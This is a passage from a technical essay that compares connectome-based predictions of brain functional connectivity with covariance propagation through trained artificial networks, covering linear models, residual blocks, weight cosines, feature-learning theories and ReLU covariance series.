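where **X** is the structural connectivity and **O** a matrix of "rules". Each rule specifies how much a connection to one region, combined with a connection to another, adds to or subtracts from a functional correlation. With a separate **O** for each of 50 adults, the predictions explained 81% of the variance, equivalent to r of about 0.9. With one **O** for everyone, they explained 20%, or r of about 0.45.

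The 81% is weak evidence that wiring determines correlations. **O** is symmetric and has as many free entries as **B**. For any invertible **X**, setting **O** = **X**⁻¹**BX**⁻ᵀ reproduces **B** perfectly. Only the team's penalty on large rules kept the fit below 100%. Their control supports this, because predictions were about as accurate when they refitted the rules to another person's wiring or to randomised wiring. Kelemen and colleagues suggest that the randomised networks worked because they preserved features such as each region's number of connections, but they acknowledge possible overfitting. The shared rules are a better guide to what wiring can predict, although the team fitted and tested them on the same people.

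*Diffusion wavelets on connectome* (Jain, Upadrasta Naga Sita and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 0.833 on brain scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. Its model is also entirely linear, but it learns a separate diffusion scale for each region. Linear models can evidently fit brain correlations closely if they have enough adjustable parameters, but a prediction from a trained network's weights alone would have no adjustable parameters.

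### Why a linear model can be enough for fMRI

Linear models can outperform nonlinear ones at predicting brain activity, even though individual neurons are strongly nonlinear. Nozari, Bertolero and colleagues (2023), in *Macroscopic resting-state brain dynamics are best described by linear models*, compared the two kinds of model on fMRI from 700 people and on recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 122 patients. They fitted each model to the recordings and tested how well it predicted the next moment of activity from earlier ones. Linear autoregressive models did best on both kinds of data, needed less computation and left less structure in the errors. The study tested linearity but not the wiring map, because the team estimated the interactions from activity.

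They identify four features of such recordings that can hide nonlinear behaviour. The first is averaging over space. Suppose 1,000 neurons each fire only if their input exceeds a threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An input of 0.3 makes 300 neurons fire, and an input of 0.6 makes 600 fire. The total is proportional to the input, even though each neuron's response is all-or-nothing. An fMRI signal sums the activity of far more neurons. Abdelnour and colleagues had used the same argument in 2014 to justify their diffusion model.

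Averaging over time has a similar effect. Blood flow responds over several seconds, so fMRI blurs fast changes together. The sum of many loosely related contributions tends towards a Gaussian distribution, and if two signals are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction of one is a linear function of the other.

Measurement noise also flattens curves. Suppose region B is silent when the activity of region A is below some threshold and fully active above it. A plot of B against a noisy measurement of A shows a gradual slope instead of a step, because measurements near the threshold come from true activity levels on both sides of it. Finally, scans are short, so they provide little data for estimating the shape of a nonlinear relationship. In the study by Messé and colleagues, an 11-minute scan yielded 196 usable images.

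The score also favours linear models. Saggio and colleagues point out that the Pearson correlation measures only linear dependence, so anything else a nonlinear model gets right adds little to its score. The models can rank differently on measures of how correlations change during a scan.

Researchers still disagree about whether resting activity is linear. *Characterization of regional differences in resting-state fMRI with a data-driven network model* notes that Nozari and colleagues judged models on predicting one step ahead, which leaves open how well the same models would reproduce functional connectivity. In *Dynamical models reveal anatomically reliable attractor landscapes embedded in resting-state brain networks*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) fitted nonlinear models to individual scans and found evidence of several attractors, meaning states or cycles that activity settles into.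 If they are right, the assumption that activity fluctuates around one stable state is false even at rest. Nozari's and Chen's findings could both be correct, since activity may look linear from one image to the next and still move between attractors over minutes.

Averaging and noise do not help the calculation in an artificial network. Researchers can record each unit exactly and on as many inputs as they like, so neither hides any nonlinearity in the unit's response.

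### The fitted coupling

The most serious objection to the brain results is that modellers choose the global coupling by comparing predictions with the same correlations they want to predict. Adjusting one number cannot make an arbitrary wiring map agree with thousands of measured pairs, but it does let modellers select the most favourable of many quite different predictions. In Saggio and colleagues' group data, the best value of c was 1.03, just below the stability limit of 1.06. Near the limit, a few slowly fading patterns dominate the prediction, as in the line of three units. Fitting improved a person's score more when that person's best value was closer to the limit.

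A few patterns also dominate the measurements, which helps explain why this works. Three patterns accounted for about 94% of the fMRI signal in the same data. In the 2018 study by Abdelnour and colleagues, ten patterns gave a score of 0.39, and all 86 gave 0.41. A model can therefore score reasonably well by getting a handful of brain-wide patterns right, while predicting little about individual pairs.

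One way to answer the objection is to fix the parameter before scoring each person. In 2014, Abdelnour and colleagues replaced each person's diffusion time with the group median, and all eight scores stayed the same to two decimal places. Messé and colleagues chose each model's coupling on the average of their 21 volunteers, with the brain divided into 160 regions, and used it for every person and for finer divisions. Neither test was fully independent, because the median and the average included the people being scored, but a parameter that barely varies between people leaves little room for overfitting.

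The meaning of the coupling c is less clear. When Saggio and colleagues fitted c separately to successive 140-second windows, the best value changed during the scan. The anatomy cannot have changed in that time, so c must partly reflect the state of the brain. In a trained artificial network, the weights already have a definite scale, so there is no c to fit, and a prediction must get the strength of indirect paths right without that adjustment.

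### Distance, missing fibres and averaging

Nearby regions tend to have both stronger connections and more similar activity, but the connections may not cause the similarity, because blood vessels and image processing can also make neighbouring signals alike. Honey and colleagues found that the inverse of the fibre length between two regions correlated with functional connectivity at 0.67. After they removed the part that distance could explain, structural connectivity still correlated with the remainder at 0.47. Distance therefore accounts for much of the match between structural and functional connectivity, but not all of it. Some of the effect of distance may also come from the connections, because correlations fell with distance in their simulation too, which did not use the regions' positions.

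Errors in the wiring map, by contrast, make the method look worse than it is. Tractography finds too few of the fibres that join the two hemispheres. In the 2018 study by Abdelnour and colleagues, the scores were 0.45 and 0.46 for single hemispheres and 0.41 for the whole brain. The review *Structure-function models of temporal, spatial, and spectral characteristics of non-invasive whole brain* describes a model that improved greatly after its makers added a small amount of connectivity between the hemispheres. But even the single-hemisphere scores are below 0.5, so the missing fibres are only part of the problem.

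Correcting the connection map with functional data makes the test circular. Saggio and colleagues inverted their formula to estimate connections from measured covariances, and obtained strong links between matching regions of the two hemispheres. Putting these estimates back into the formula would reproduce the measured correlations by construction.

Group averages score better than individuals partly because averaging removes noise. Repeated scans show how much noise limits the scores. If two scans of the same person correlate at ρ and differ only by independent noise, a perfect prediction of the stable part would correlate with either scan at √ρ. Honey and colleagues' repeated scans correlated at 0.38 to 0.69 for the 998 patches, so a perfect prediction would score between 0.62 and 0.83. If other teams' scans are about as reliable, individual scores of 0.2 to 0.45 are too low to be explained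 by noise alone.

Averaging also removes real differences between people, which the models predict poorly. Saggio and colleagues could not match each person's functional connectivity to that person's wiring. The 14 connection matrices had an average correlation of 0.82 between people, compared with 0.6 for functional connectivity. In the comparison by Messé and colleagues, predictions grouped by model, not by person. The brain results therefore mostly show that the method captures what typical brains have in common. Someone studying a trained network usually wants to know about that particular network and how it differs from another with the same architecture.

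### Variances, which the correlation score ignores

A model can predict correlations well and still get the size of each region's fluctuations wrong. *Network Mechanisms Underlying the Regional Diversity of Variance and Time Scales* (Ponce-Alvarez, 2025) examined these fluctuations in 100 people from the Human Connectome Project. Regions with stronger connections fluctuated more slowly but had lower variance.

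In simple cases, the basic noise-driven model predicts more variance in better-connected units, the opposite of the pattern observed in brains. In the line 1–2–3 with w = 0.5, the middle unit has twice the variance of an isolated unit, and the ends have 1.5 times. Ponce-Alvarez found that two nonlinear models could reproduce the observed pattern for some parameter values, even when all regions were identical. In one of them, a region responds to the difference between its neighbours' activity and its own, so strong connections also damp its activity.

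This form of coupling can produce the pattern in a linear model too. If each unit in the line receives w times the difference between each neighbour's activity and its own, the steady-state covariance becomes

**C** = (s²/2)(**I** + **D** − **W**)⁻¹

where **D** is a diagonal matrix of each unit's total connection strength. With w = 2, the middle unit has 0.43 times the variance of an isolated unit, and the ends have 0.52 times. The middle unit is also slower. Its correlation with its own past takes 2.1 units of time to fall to 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the ends. A test that compares covariances as well as correlations would therefore reveal errors in the assumed coupling that a correlation score can miss. Such a test is easy in artificial networks, where researchers know the scale of every unit's activity.

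### Single neurons

A brain region contains millions of neurons, whereas a unit in an artificial network is a single element with its own activation function. Single neurons are therefore a closer comparison, but a wiring map alone has been much less adequate for predicting correlations between neurons than between regions.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a nearly complete map of their connections since 1986. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time while they recorded the others in the worm's head. They measured effective connectivity, rather than functional connectivity, for 23,433 pairs of neurons. The results differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy, partly because neurons also release signalling molecules that reach other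 neurons without a direct connection. These effects were weaker or absent in mutant worms that could not release the molecules normally. The measured effects predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did.

The assumption that the map includes every connection failed here. The map was accurate in what it showed, but it omitted an entire route of communication. A layered artificial network has no such unmapped route.

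A wiring map also lacks information about the neurons themselves, such as how quickly they respond and how much input they need before they become active. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from the known connections among 64 cell types in the fruit fly's motion-detection pathways. They estimated the unknown properties of the neurons and strengths of individual synapses by training the network to detect motion in videos, without fitting it to any recordings of neurons. The resulting activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The wiring was informative only in combination with a good guess about what the circuit is for and realistic inputs.

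Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied the same gap in theory. They gave an artificial "student" network the same weights as a "teacher" network but different individual neuron properties, then trained those properties to reproduce the teacher's activity. Matching the teacher's output on a task was often not enough, and the student's internal activity could remain quite different. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons usually resolved the ambiguity. The number of neurons needed depended mainly on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the total number of neurons.

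The quantities that were unknown in these two studies are known for a trained artificial network. The constant added to each unit's input is stored with the weights, and the activation function is part of the design. Anyone with the weights file therefore has the equivalent of the whole teacher network, and needs only a description of the inputs and a way to propagate that description through the nonlinear units.

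## Applying the calculation to a layered network

Unlike the brain models, a layered network has no loops in its connections, and its activity varies because its inputs vary rather than because noise enters every unit. Keeping all units linear at first separates the effects of these two differences from those of an activation function.

### Paths end at the last layer

If we number the units from the first layer to the last and put their activities into one vector **x**, every non-zero entry of the connection matrix **W** lies below the diagonal, because no unit sends a connection to its own layer or an earlier one. All the eigenvalues of **W** are therefore zero, as in the shared-driver network, so the noise-driven model is stable for any weights and has no critical coupling.

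The path series also comes to an end. Each step along a path moves forward one layer, so with three layers of units, counting the inputs as one, no path has more than two steps. **W**³ is zero, and the series is exactly

(**I** − **W**)⁻¹ = **I** + **W** + **W**²

In general it has as many terms as the network has layers of units.

In the four-sample example, unit A adds two inputs and unit B subtracts the second from the first. If an output unit C subtracts B from A, two paths lead from input 1 to C, with products 1 × 1 and 1 × (−1) that cancel. The two paths from input 2 have products 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1), which add up to 2. C is therefore twice input 2, which holds in all four samples.

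Stability in this sense means the sum is finite, but activity can still be very large. For example, ten successive weights of 3 multiply an input by 59,049.

### A forward pass is the static model

The static model of brain activity was **x** = c**Wx** + **e**. A linear layered network satisfies this equation exactly, with c = 1, if the first entries of **e** hold the current input and the remaining entries hold the constant (the bias) that each unit adds to its sum. Solving for the entries of **x** from the first layer to the last is the same as running the network.

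The equation is harder to justify for brains. Messé and colleagues note that one can read it as the equilibrium point of a dynamic process, but that other researchers have challenged this reading because in a steady state only the statistics, not the activities, stay the same. That objection does not apply to a layered network, which reaches equilibrium separately for each input.

The biases shift the averages and have no effect on covariances. All the variation therefore enters at the first layer. In the covariance formula of the static model, the noise matrix **D** is zero except in the block that belongs to the inputs, where it equals the input covariance. The formula then reduces to a rule that takes one layer at a time:

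**S**next = **WSW**ᵀ

Here **S** is the covariance of one layer, and **W** holds only the weights from that layer to the next. The receiving layer's covariance is **WSW**ᵀ because its deviation from its average is **W** times the sending layer's deviation, and covariance is the average of the deviation vector times its own transpose. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) uses the same rule for the linear half of each layer. Its algorithm starts from the mean and covariance of the inputs, which the user has to supply.

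In the example, the inputs have variances 4 and 1 and no covariance. The rule gives A and B variances of 5 and a covariance of 3, as before. It gives C a variance of 5 + 5 − 2 × 3 = 4. The covariance of C with A is 5 − 3 = 2, so their correlation is 2/√(4 × 5) = 0.45. For linear units these figures are exact, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

Brain models usually assume independent noise of equal strength in every unit. That assumption is wrong here because the two inputs have different variances, 4 and 1, and because A and B have no noise of their own. If the inputs and the extra noise in A and B are all given a variance of 1, the predicted correlation of A and B is zero. Correcting the input variances raises the prediction to 3/6 = 0.5, and then removing the extra noise raises it to the true value of 0.6.

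The version with continuous dynamics is worse, even if noise enters only at the first layer. Consider a chain with one unit per layer. In a real forward pass, every unit is a fixed multiple of the input, so every correlation is 1 or −1. The Lyapunov equation describes units that respond gradually, so each lags behind the one before it. With positive weights, the predicted correlation with the input is 0.71 one layer after the input, 0.41 after two layers, and 0.22 after three. The static version, with noise confined to the inputs, is therefore the right one to use for a layered network.

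When noise enters only through the inputs, a hundred linear units that receive the same two inputs can vary in only two independent ways, so their covariance matrix has no inverse. The methods described earlier for inferring connections from correlations require that inverse, so they would need modification here.

### Residual connections

Many deep networks, including transformers, add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing it. A linear block of this kind computes **x** + **Wx**, and its covariance rule is

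**S**next = (**I** + **W**)**S**(**I** + **W**)ᵀ = **S** + **WS** + **SW**ᵀ + **WSW**ᵀ

The weight graph still has no loops, since a residual connection only adds a weight of 1 from each unit to the corresponding unit in the next layer. But there are many more paths, because a signal can pass through the weights or skip them at every block. With 12 blocks, this gives 2¹² = 4,096 products of matrices, from the identity up to the product of all 12.

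Residual connections carry the input covariance forward, and each block modifies it. Suppose that two uncorrelated units each have variance 1, and that each block adds half of the second unit's activity to the first. Their correlation is 0.45 after one block and 0.83 after three. Without the residual connections, the same weights would set the second unit to zero after one layer and both units to zero after two.

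The two middle terms, **WS** + **SW**ᵀ, look like **AC** + **CA**ᵀ in the Lyapunov equation. If the weights are small, a block resembles one short time step of the brain model. But the brain model reaches a steady state because incoming noise balances the pull towards rest. A linear residual network has neither the noise nor the pull, and its weights change from block to block. It therefore has no steady state to solve for, and one has to compute the covariance block by block.

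### Weight cosines and correlations

The rule gives the correlation between two units i and j in the same layer as

**w**ᵢᵀ**Sw**ⱼ / √(**w**ᵢᵀ**Sw**ᵢ × **w**ⱼᵀ**Sw**ⱼ)

where **w**ᵢ is the vector of weights into unit i. Outgoing weights do not appear. This explains how networks of the kind Ostojic and Fusi describe can have groups of units that differ in their connections but not in their activity: the grouping lies in how incoming weights pair up with outgoing ones, and only the incoming ones affect correlations within the layer.

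Without **S**, the expression becomes the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. The cosine is tempting as a predictor, because anyone with the weights can compute it. It ignores the input covariance, though, and with only two inputs it can already be badly wrong:

| Incoming weights | Variances of the inputs | Correlation of the inputs | Cosine of the weights | Correlation of the units |
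|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 4 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | −0.9 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 and 4 | −0.9 | 0.71 | −0.68 |

In the second row, each unit copies one input, so the units are as correlated as the inputs. In the fourth row, the two inputs nearly cancel in the unit that adds them, so little of the sum resembles input 1. If input 2 also varies more than input 1, as in the last row, input 2 dominates the sum and the correlation between the units becomes negative.

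The cosine gives the right correlation for every pair of weight vectors if and only if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The second and third rows show why. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of zero, but their units are uncorrelated only if the inputs are. The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) also have a cosine of zero, but the covariance of their units is the difference between the two input variances, so the variances must be equal. The same argument applies to any two inputs of a larger network. Neighbouring pixels of an image, for example, are correlated, so the weights alone are not enough for a network that takes images as input.

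### Rescaling a unit

The size of the noise that the brain models add to each unit raises a further difficulty. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number *a* multiplies its output by *a*. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by *a* and dividing its outgoing weights by *a* therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The unit's activity becomes *a* times as large, but the real correlations stay the same because correlations do not depend on scale.

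A model with fixed noise in each unit gives different answers for these equivalent networks. Suppose that one input of variance 1 drives two ReLU units with weight 1 each, and multiply the incoming weights of both units by a. The two units always have identical activity. With noise of variance 1 in every unit, the linear models predict:

| Factor a | Static model | Noise-driven dynamics | Real correlation |
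|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1 |

Changing the scaling factor a can move the predicted correlation almost anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing what the network does, so no single nonzero noise level can be right for all these networks. The rule **S**next = **WSW**ᵀ, which has no noise term, predicts the same correlations for every a. Rescaling a unit multiplies its row and column of the covariance matrix by a, and this factor cancels when the correlation is computed.

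The rescaling leaves weight cosines unchanged only in the first layer. In later layers, a unit's incoming weights are the outgoing weights of earlier units, which the rescaling changes. For example, two units with incoming weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of zero. If the rescaling halves the first sending unit's activity and doubles its outgoing weights to compensate, the incoming weights become (2, 1) and (2, −1) and the cosine rises to 0.6, although the network behaves the same.

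Training usually fixes the scale. Weight decay, a common part of training, steadily shrinks all weights, which amounts to penalizing the sum of their squares. For a given function, that sum is smallest when, for each ReLU unit, the squares of the incoming weights (and of the bias, if the decay applies to it) add up to the same total as the squares of the outgoing weights. The function alone does not fix the weights, so any regular relation between trained weights and activity must come from the training procedure.

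### What trained weights reveal about their inputs

A weights file does not include the input covariance. The weights may carry some information about it, because training fits them to the data, but in some simple cases they carry none. Suppose a linear unit reads two inputs of variance 1 and must learn to output the first. The weights with the smallest squared error are (1, 0) whether the inputs are uncorrelated or correlated at 0.9, so no method that uses only the final weights can tell the two data sets apart.

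Weight decay changes this a little. If the penalty is a tenth of the sum of squared weights, added to the average squared error, the best weights are (0.91, 0) for uncorrelated inputs and about (0.73, 0.23) for inputs correlated at 0.9. Splitting the weight between two inputs that carry nearly the same signal reduces the penalty. However, one would have to know what the unit was trained to compute to work out the covariance from these weights.

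The best-known proposal about what trained weights encode is the neural feature ansatz. It concerns the matrix **W**ᵀ**W**, which has one row and one column for each input to a layer. Its diagonal entries are the total squared weight on each input, and its other entries measure how similarly the layer weights two inputs. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) propose that in a trained network this matrix is proportional to the average gradient outer product. Each entry of that second matrix is the slope of the network's output with respect to one input, multiplied by its slope with respect to another (or the same) input, and averaged over the data. It shows which inputs, and which combinations of them, affect the output most.

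In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. This comparison used each layer's final weights minus its initial weights, so the figure does not apply directly when only the final weights are available.

The ansatz relates weights to how the network uses its inputs, not to how the inputs vary. In one experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues joined photographs of objects to images of handwritten digits and trained a network to classify the pairs. The first layer put its weight mainly on the digit pixels, although the photographs varied too. In another, they coloured a small star in the corner of each picture according to its class, and trained a network on 553 pictures of aeroplanes and trucks. The network fitted the training pictures almost perfectly but scored only about 80% on new ones. With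 more training, its weights shifted to the star and the score rose to 99.38%. The training data were the same throughout, so the weights cannot have been tracking the input covariance.

For linear networks, the theory confirms this. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a linear network with L weight matrices whose product is **M**. They assume training in infinitely small steps from a balanced start, meaning that **WW**ᵀ for each layer equals **W**ᵀ**W** for the next. The first layer then satisfies

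**W**₁ᵀ**W**₁ = (**M**ᵀ**M**)^(1/L)

at every moment of training. With weight decay, an unbalanced start leads to the same result in the end. The first-layer matrix thus contains nothing about the inputs that is not already in the overall map **M**. If the correct outputs are an exact linear function of the inputs, a fully trained network reproduces that function for any input covariance that leaves the solution unique, as the unit that copied input 1 did.

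Tansley and colleagues also give a small ReLU network for which the ansatz fails at every exponent. The network computes the sum of the positive parts of its two inputs, using two hidden units that each receive a different input. **W**ᵀ**W** is therefore diagonal, but the gradient matrix is not, because both units are active for a quarter of the inputs. The network still computes the function perfectly if one input varies over twice the range, so here too the input covariance can change while the weights stay the same.

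High scores in such comparisons should be treated with some caution. In a five-layer linear network that Tansley and colleagues trained, the cosine similarity between the two sides of the ansatz was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after. Both matrices have large positive diagonals, which makes them similar even when the network has learned nothing.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) found that the main directions of the gradient matrix in its ReLU networks lay close to a particular low-dimensional subspace. That subspace held 83% to 90% of the gradient matrix's total but only 29% to 50% of the squared weights. The two shares would be equal if **W**ᵀ**W** were simply proportional to the gradient matrix. The test did not cover versions of the ansatz with an exponent, such as the square root, which would spread the total more evenly.

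### An exact condition with two unknowns

A more secure relation comes from the fact that a fully trained network no longer changes. At that point the pull of weight decay, λ**W**, exactly balances the average push from the training examples. Therefore

**W** = −(1/nλ) × Σ **g**ᵢ**h**ᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over n training examples, **h**ᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and **g**ᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, multiply both sides by **W**ᵀ. This turns the left side into **W**ᵀ**W**, and the right side into a sum of products between the inputs and the gradients with respect to those inputs.

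The condition gives some information about the data. Each unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of training inputs, so a pixel that is zero in every training image must have zero weight. However, a zero weight does not mean that the pixel was always zero, as the ignored photographs show. The input covariance also cannot be solved for, because inputs and gradients appear only as products, and computing the gradients requires running the network on the data.

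Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the condition on ReLU networks trained to classify digits and small photographs. The condition generally matched **W**ᵀ**W** better than the ansatz did, but only at the end of training. The match was poor for most of training, then improved sharply.

The paper also constructs a case in which the exact condition and the ansatz give different predictions. A network with four inputs and squared activation functions had to learn 0.02 × x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost all the data sat at the point (1, 1, 0, 0), where small changes in x₃ or x₄ have no effect on the output, so the gradient matrix was concentrated on inputs 1 and 2. But the network needed much larger weights on inputs 3 and 4, because the coefficient of x₁x₂ is tiny. The cosine similarity with **W**ᵀ**W** was 0.994 for the exact condition and below 0.068 for the ansatz.

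### Alignment of weights with activity

One hypothesis does connect weights directly to covariances. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, call it the canonical representation hypothesis. It has six parts, two of which matter here. After training, the covariance of a layer's inputs should be proportional to **W**ᵀ**W**, and the covariance of its outputs, before any activation function, should be proportional to **WW**ᵀ. (Strictly, these are averages of products without subtracting the means, but the team did subtract the means in its experiments.)

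The input relation would supply the missing covariance, and the output relation would make that covariance unnecessary. This is because the entries of **WW**ᵀ become the weight cosines when they are scaled the way covariances are scaled to give correlations. Training would therefore arrange the inputs and weights so that the cosines predict the correlations.

The two relations generally give different predictions. If the input covariance is proportional to **W**ᵀ**W**, the rule **WSW**ᵀ makes the output covariance proportional to (**WW**ᵀ)². For two units with weight vectors of equal length and a cosine of 0.5, the output relation gives a correlation of 0.5 and the input relation gives 0.8. Both relations can hold only if all the non-zero eigenvalues of **WW**ᵀ are equal, in which case the layer rotates the activity it lets through without stretching it. Ziyin and colleagues prove this and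 treat it as an ideal that real layers approach to different degrees.

Their explanation is that noise in the gradients, which comes from training on a few examples at a time, spreads the activity out, while weight decay contracts it, and the two balance. According to their theory, the output relation remains strong when weight decay is weak, but the input relation does not. Consistent with this, all six relations held well in their experiments with fully connected networks when weight decay was strong. So the evidence is better for using cosines as predictors than for inferring the input covariance from the weights.

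The alignment also depends on depth. In an 18-layer image classifier, it exceeded 0.7 in the last layers early in training and kept improving. Ziyin and colleagues found weaker alignment in early layers, where the activity varies in many more independent ways. Unfortunately, the first layer is where one would most like to recover the covariance of the data.

The most favourable case is the last hidden layer of a classifier that fits its training data perfectly. For this layer, under an added assumption about the gradients, they prove their hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse, a known effect in which all examples of a class produce the same activity vector and the vectors for different classes are at right angles.

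Their alignment score also differs from the score used for brains. It is a correlation over all entries of two matrices, including the diagonal, so similar variances, or merely a large diagonal in both matrices, can raise it. A high score therefore does not guarantee an equally good prediction for pairs of different units. They also scaled each activity vector to length 1 before computing covariances.

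Where the hypothesis fails, Ziyin and colleagues expect the matrices to be related by powers instead. The exponent depends on which of the six relations still hold. In one case it is negative, which means the layer puts its largest weights on the directions in which its inputs vary least. The weights alone do not show which case applies.

The evidence from language models is also mixed. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) breaks weight matrices from BERT, Pythia and Llama down into input directions, each with a singular value that gives the factor by which the matrix stretches it. The paper then compares these directions with the eigenvectors of the measured input covariance. In one feedforward matrix of BERT, the overlap exceeded 0.5, compared with roughly 0.1 expected by chance. It was high for directions that the matrix stretched unusually strongly and for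 some that it stretched unusually little. The matrices that write the output of attention into the residual stream showed almost no overlap. Weights can thus help identify some of the covariance eigenvectors without showing how much the inputs vary along them.

A language model uses a matrix to turn its final activity into a score for each token. Some researchers have used this matrix's covariance to define the natural geometry of the activity. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested this idea in 17 models by mapping activity between languages, and found no measurable benefit from the matrix's particular directions. Directions in the activity that represented concepts lay mostly where the matrix's covariance was small.

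### Comparing two sets of weights

We can learn more about a layer's inputs if we have the network's weights from both before and after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). Let **Δ** be the change in the layer's weights. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (Hameed, Tam and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, **Δ**ᵀ**Δ** is roughly proportional to the matrix of average products between pairs of the layer's inputs.

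Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of Σ **gh**ᵀ, as in the exact condition above. Multiplying the total change by its transpose gives a sum over all pairs of examples. Each term is the product of the two inputs, **hh′**ᵀ, times the dot product of the two examples' gradients, **g** · **g′**.

The sum comes close to the input covariance if three conditions hold:

- The terms that pair different examples mostly cancel.
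- The size of an example's gradient is unrelated to its inputs.
- The covariance stays about the same during fine-tuning.

Hameed and colleagues measured all three errors in an image model fine-tuned on eight tasks and found them relatively small. Their estimates were consistently closer than the identity matrix to covariances measured on 300 samples. Weight cosines assume that the covariance is the identity matrix, so these estimates are a direct improvement on them. The unknown scale doesn't affect correlations because it cancels out.

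The conditions can fail. With only one output, the terms that pair different examples do not cancel. If the unit that copies input 1 starts from zero weights and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, its weights change by (1, 0), so the estimate assigns no variance to input 2 and no covariance to the pair. The estimate's cosine similarity with the true covariance is 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the identity matrix. The estimate also cannot have a higher rank than **Δ**. Some of the team's models used a form of fine-tuning that limits **Δ** to rank 16, so for those the estimate covers at most 16 directions.

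The team wanted to merge several fine-tuned models into one, which requires each model's input covariance. On a large language model fine-tuned for seven tasks, merging with the estimates gave 79.8% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the next best method that used no data. But merging accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good the estimates are. For three models trained by reinforcement learning, merging scored 54.2 on average with the estimates and only 49.4 with measured covariances, so something other than accurate covariances must have helped.

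The choice of difference matters. *The Reference Matters* (2026) examines the change in **W**ᵀ**W** during fine-tuning, instead of **Δ**ᵀ**Δ**, and describes it as a "covariance-like" shift. To first order, that change is a sum of products of inputs and gradients, so it has the same two unknowns as the exact condition of Boix-Adsera and colleagues.

Even a perfect estimate of the input covariance from the weights would describe only the training data, whereas a main reason for predicting correlations is to see how they change with other inputs. For the first layer, the covariance of any set of inputs is easy to compute directly. For 784-pixel images, it has 307,720 distinct entries, which can be computed in one pass through the images without running the network.

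## What an activation function does to a correlation

The layer rule **S**next = **WSW**ᵀ is exact for linear units, but most real networks also apply an activation function. Its effect is easiest to see for a single pair of units. Let yᵢ and yⱼ be the total inputs to two units, including biases, and let zᵢ = φ(yᵢ) and zⱼ = φ(yⱼ) be their activities. Suppose yᵢ and yⱼ are jointly Gaussian with correlation r. We want to find the correlation between zᵢ and zⱼ.

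### The covariance series

Wright and colleagues answer this with a power series in r. Let μᵢ and σᵢ be the mean and standard deviation of yᵢ, and let aᵢₖ be σᵢᵏ times the k-th derivative of unit i's average activity with respect to μᵢ. Then

Cov(zᵢ, zⱼ) = r aᵢ₁aⱼ₁ + (r²/2) aᵢ₂aⱼ₂ + (r³/6) aᵢ₃aⱼ₃ + …

with a factor of rᵏ/k! in front of the k-th term. Setting j = i and r = 1 gives the variance of zᵢ. The series works for ReLU despite its corner, because averaging over a Gaussian input smooths the corner out.

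A small increase in μᵢ raises every input to the unit by the same amount, so the first derivative of the average activity is the average slope of the activation function over those inputs. This average slope is the unit's gain, γᵢ. A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is active and 0 when it is not, so its gain is the share of inputs that activate it.

Since aᵢ₁ = σᵢγᵢ, the first term of the series is

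r σᵢσⱼ γᵢγⱼ = γᵢγⱼ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) = (γᵢ**w**ᵢ)ᵀ **S** (γⱼ**w**ⱼ)

This is the linear layer rule with each unit's incoming weights multiplied by its gain. A linear method omits exactly the terms from r² onwards.

The series also implies that an activation function can weaken a correlation between Gaussian inputs but never strengthen it. No power of r in the series is larger in magnitude than r itself, so the covariance is at most |r| times the product of the two units' standard deviations.

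### ReLU units at and below threshold

Two ReLU units whose inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 are each active half the time. The first four values of aₖ are 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399. For r = 0.5, the first term is 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125, the second adds 0.0199, and the rest add 0.0004, for a covariance of 0.145. Each unit's variance is 0.341, so the correlation is 0.145/0.341 = 0.43.

For r = −0.5, only the first term changes sign. The covariance is −0.125 + 0.0199 + 0.0004 = −0.105, and the correlation is −0.31. For r = −1, the correlation is −0.47, even though the two units' inputs are exact opposites.

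One can check these figures without a series. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, derive a closed formula for the average product of two ReLU activities. For inputs with mean 0 and variance 1 it reduces to

(√(1 − r²) + r(π/2 + arcsin r)) / 2π

Subtracting the product of the two means, 1/2π, gives the same covariances.

A unit's bias and the means of its inputs now affect covariances, which they did not in a linear network. They set how far the average input lies from the threshold, and the covariances depend heavily on that distance. In the table, both units have the same mean input, and "first term" is the first term of the series divided by the true variance.

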